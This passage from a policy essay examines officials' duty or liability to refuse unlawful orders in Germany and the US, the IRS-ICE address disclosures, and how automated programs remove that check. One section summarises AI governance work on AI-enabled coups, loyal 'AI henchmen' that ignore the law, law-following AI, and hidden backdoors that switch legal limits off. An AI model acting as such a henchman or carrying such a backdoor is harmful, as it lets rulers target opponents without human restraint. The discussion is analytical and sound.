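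Suppose the fictitious agency were in Germany and ordered its officials to calculate debts by averaging annual income, as Robodebt did. An official who saw the flaw would have to object, twice if necessary. If the higher superior confirmed the order, the official would have to sign, because an unlawful debt calculation is not obviously a crime. The duty to object therefore doesn't allow the official to refuse. It mainly produces a document showing which superior knew of the objection and took responsibility, and some superiors will reconsider the order before taking responsibility in writing.

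The duty also does not cover many of the people who work for the state. In 2021 the direct federal administration had about 320,000 staff, of whom some 180,000 were civil servants or judges (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021). Section 63 does not apply to the others, who have employment contracts. The constitution reserves sovereign powers for civil servants, and this has some practical value because it gives those powers to people who must object. If a program issues the notices, only the people who commission or approve it can object, and they have one chance to do so for all 10,000 notices a week.

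### American certifying officers

In the United States, officials who certify payments have something much closer to a veto. Under section 3325 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a disbursing official of the executive branch may pay out money only if the head of the agency or an officer with written authority has certified the voucher. Section 3528, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts in the voucher, the calculation and the legality of the payment. If the payment is illegal, the officer must repay it.

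This liability is personal and automatic, according to *Job Aid 2*, a training sheet from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury's payments office. An officer who certifies $50,000 for a purpose that Congress never funded owes the government that amount. She can apply for relief afterwards, for instance if she relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable care. She may also avoid liability if more than three years have passed.

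Under Section 3529, an officer in doubt can ask for a ruling before signing from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and must answer. But in 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Constitution did not allow the Comptroller General to release executive officers from liability, and that such a ruling would not protect them. The Justice Department would not, however, sue an officer who had obtained and followed an opinion from her own agency's general counsel. The training sheet therefore sends officers to their general counsel. Their safest source of advice is a lawyer inside the executive branch, whom the administration can replace more easily than it can replace the Comptroller General.

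Even this requirement has exceptions. An agency may check only some of its smaller vouchers, and under the U.S. Code's *Auditing and Settling Accounts* an officer who acts in good faith is not liable for those that an approved procedure leaves unchecked. The U.S. Code's *Warrants* requires both the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller General to sign before money leaves the Treasury, but they can waive this by joint regulation.

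A more basic limit is that certification guards against improper payments but not against withholding, so a government could cut off a critic's pension without a certifying officer. The Department of the Interior tells its officers that they are accountable only for the amount of an illegal, improper or incorrect payment. An officer who certifies $1,000 that the woman should not receive may owe $1,000, but if the agency wrongly withholds $1,000 from her, there is no improper payment to repay. Section 3325 also exempts set-offs from the disbursing official's accountability. A careful officer therefore has a financial reason to refuse doubtful payments but none to refuse doubtful deductions.

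### The argument that refusal restrains rulers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a "crucial check on power". A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate. The report is mostly about soldiers and coups, but it adds that loyal systems in civilian government could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents.

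*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) puts more weight on punishment. A subordinate who carries out a criminal order can go to prison even if the person who gave it has immunity. An "AI henchman", the paper's term for a system that is loyal but indifferent to the law, does not fear prison. In one example, such systems choose political opponents for tax audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge. The longer article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al. 2025), adds that governments act only through people, so the law restrains a government partly by giving those people duties. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear.

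Automation can remove this restraint even if the machines are neither loyal nor intelligent. The deduction programs in the table are enough, since each does something an official might have refused to do. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) makes the related claim that automation let Robodebt, a disastrous policy, continue long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy. This is plausible mainly because officers could not have opened 20,000 cases a week by hand. Needing human labour limits the harm an unlawful policy can do, even if every official obeys.

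O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would build the refusal into the software. They want Congress to fund AI agents for surveillance, prosecution and other coercive work only if the government first shows that they refuse unlawful orders. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* likewise describes such refusal as especially important for governments, because it would prevent unlawful acts rather than leave them to be punished afterwards. Such a system would have no career to protect, and it might know the law better than most clerks.

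Law-following software could be a valuable extra safeguard, but it is a poor substitute for officials, whom nobody can reprogram. Officials can disagree about an order, whereas copies of one model will probably all reach the same conclusion, and whoever can change the model changes every copy at once. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the danger of a hidden "backdoor" that switches the legal limits off. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) adds that a new government inherits its predecessor's systems and may undermine them openly or covertly.

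### What happened when tax officials refused

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, asked the IRS for taxpayers' home addresses. Disclosing tax data without legal authority is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. ICE's first request, in February, covered about 700,000 people, and a senior IRS official replied that the law did not permit it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows*. In June ICE made a request covering more than seven million people. Andrew De Mello, the IRS's acting chief lawyer, found legal deficiencies in it and refused. ProPublica reports that De Mello had replaced another lawyer who had refused, and that he lost the post two days after his own refusal.

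Meanwhile, IRS engineers were building a program to answer such requests in bulk. According to plans ProPublica obtained, the program would reject an entry that lacked a criminal statute or the date of a removal order, but it could not check whether a criminal investigation existed. On 7 August the IRS released 47,289 addresses in response to a request about 1.28 million people. Thomson Reuters explains that the program tested only whether ICE had filled in the address field, so it accepted entries such as "Unknown Address". Nearly 5% of the disclosures involved data that may have been incomplete or insufficient.

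The following June, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA) published *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026). The report found that the program could not match records accurately and consistently, as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026).

The administration maintained that the sharing was lawful, and in May 2025 a judge had upheld the general agreement behind it. A case was still before a federal appeals court a year later, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Report on ICE Data Sharing Case Undercuts IRS Stance, Group Says* (2026). Whatever the courts decide, the episode supports both sides of the argument about refusal. Several engineers and lawyers avoided the project for fear of prosecution, and the refusals may have delayed the release by months. But the administration could replace the lawyers, and once the program was running, nobody could refuse an individual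 name because nobody had to consider each one.

### Objections to relying on refusal

One objection is that officials mostly do as they are told, as Robodebt's compliance officers did. This is a strong reason not to treat an official's presence as a safeguard in itself. It is a weaker objection to the argument about unlawful rule, because a government that expects even a few refusals may hesitate to give an unlawful order, and the evidence that officials obey cannot include orders that were never given.

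Officials who refuse can also lose their posts or have the case reassigned. In the United States, 5 U.S.C. 2302 forbids managers to punish most federal employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. German civil servants usually hold their posts for life. Neither rule stops a manager from giving the case to a more willing colleague, and an American employee who is fired may have to win a long dispute to get the job back.

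A third objection is that officials can obstruct lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because the Supreme Court had recognised same-sex marriage, and defied a federal court's order to resume. The judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies issued the licences. The next year Kentucky removed the clerks' names from the form. A strong right to refuse would have protected Davis too, unless it excluded officials who defy a court. The German procedure handles ordinary disputes sensibly, because the official can delay an order and make a superior take responsibility for it but cannot block a policy indefinitely.

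*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions the premise that machines would serve a ruler better than people do. It argues that "machine loyalty" only simulates loyalty, that autonomous systems could break the law or turn against an authoritarian state, and that such a state would also face more redundant and disaffected citizens. This may be true of highly autonomous agents, but it does little to protect people who receive debt notices, because a program that only subtracts one sum from another cannot refuse an order.

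### Two hundred officers, five or none

Suppose a statute forbids the fictitious agency to send an overpayment notice without an officer's signature. The agency has 200 officers, who each sign 50 notices a week. A minister orders them to use an unlawful way of calculating income, and 60 refuse. They stop 3,000 of the 10,000 notices each week.

If five officers sign 2,000 notices each, a single refusal stops 2,000 notices. But the agency now needs only five willing people, and it can choose them from the 140 who did not object. Even if it picked five of the original 200 at random, the chance that none of them would refuse would be about one in six. If a program issues the notices and the law requires no signature, no official can refuse at this step.

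The figure of 3,000 holds only if nobody else signs the refused notices. At half an hour each, 50 notices take 25 hours, so an officer with a forty-hour week could sign 80. The 140 willing officers could sign 11,200, more than the 10,000 the agency sends. More than 75 officers would have to refuse before any notice went unsigned, and with 100 refusals the agency would fall short by 2,000.

The sum also assumes that officers recognise the unlawful rule and that each decides independently. Many would see only a correct calculation, and in a real office the first few refusals may encourage others, or the first dismissal may frighten them. The sum also doesn't show who is right. If the calculation were lawful and the 60 officers simply disliked the policy, they would hold up about 2,880 correct demands to stop 120 wrong ones.

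### What makes a refusal count

Having many signers helps only if managers cannot move work from one signer to another. German courts solve a similar problem by assigning cases under a plan made in advance, so nobody can choose the judge. An agency could allocate notices by district or file number in the same way, and require a written reason for every reassignment. In the example, the 60 refusals would then stop 3,000 notices, at least until somebody justified moving them.

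Job protection makes it easier for officials who depend on their salaries to refuse, but it has to cover transfers as well as dismissals. Personal liability gives them a reason to refuse, but only for the acts it covers. If officers were liable for wrongful deductions as well as wrongful payments, American law would no longer push them towards withholding money. But officers who could owe money either way might refuse to sign anything difficult, so they would need the advance rulings and relief from liability that certifying officers have. The German approach, which lifts officials' responsibility once a superior confirms the order, is gentler on them but produces less resistance.

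An official's refusal matters little if the step is valid without the signature, because the agency can then ignore the refusal. Even if the step is invalid, somebody has to notice. Banks in New South Wales paid out on unlawful garnishee orders for three years because they could not tell whether an official had considered them. An American disbursing official, by contrast, may pay only on a certified voucher, so a missing certification can stop the money before it leaves the Treasury.
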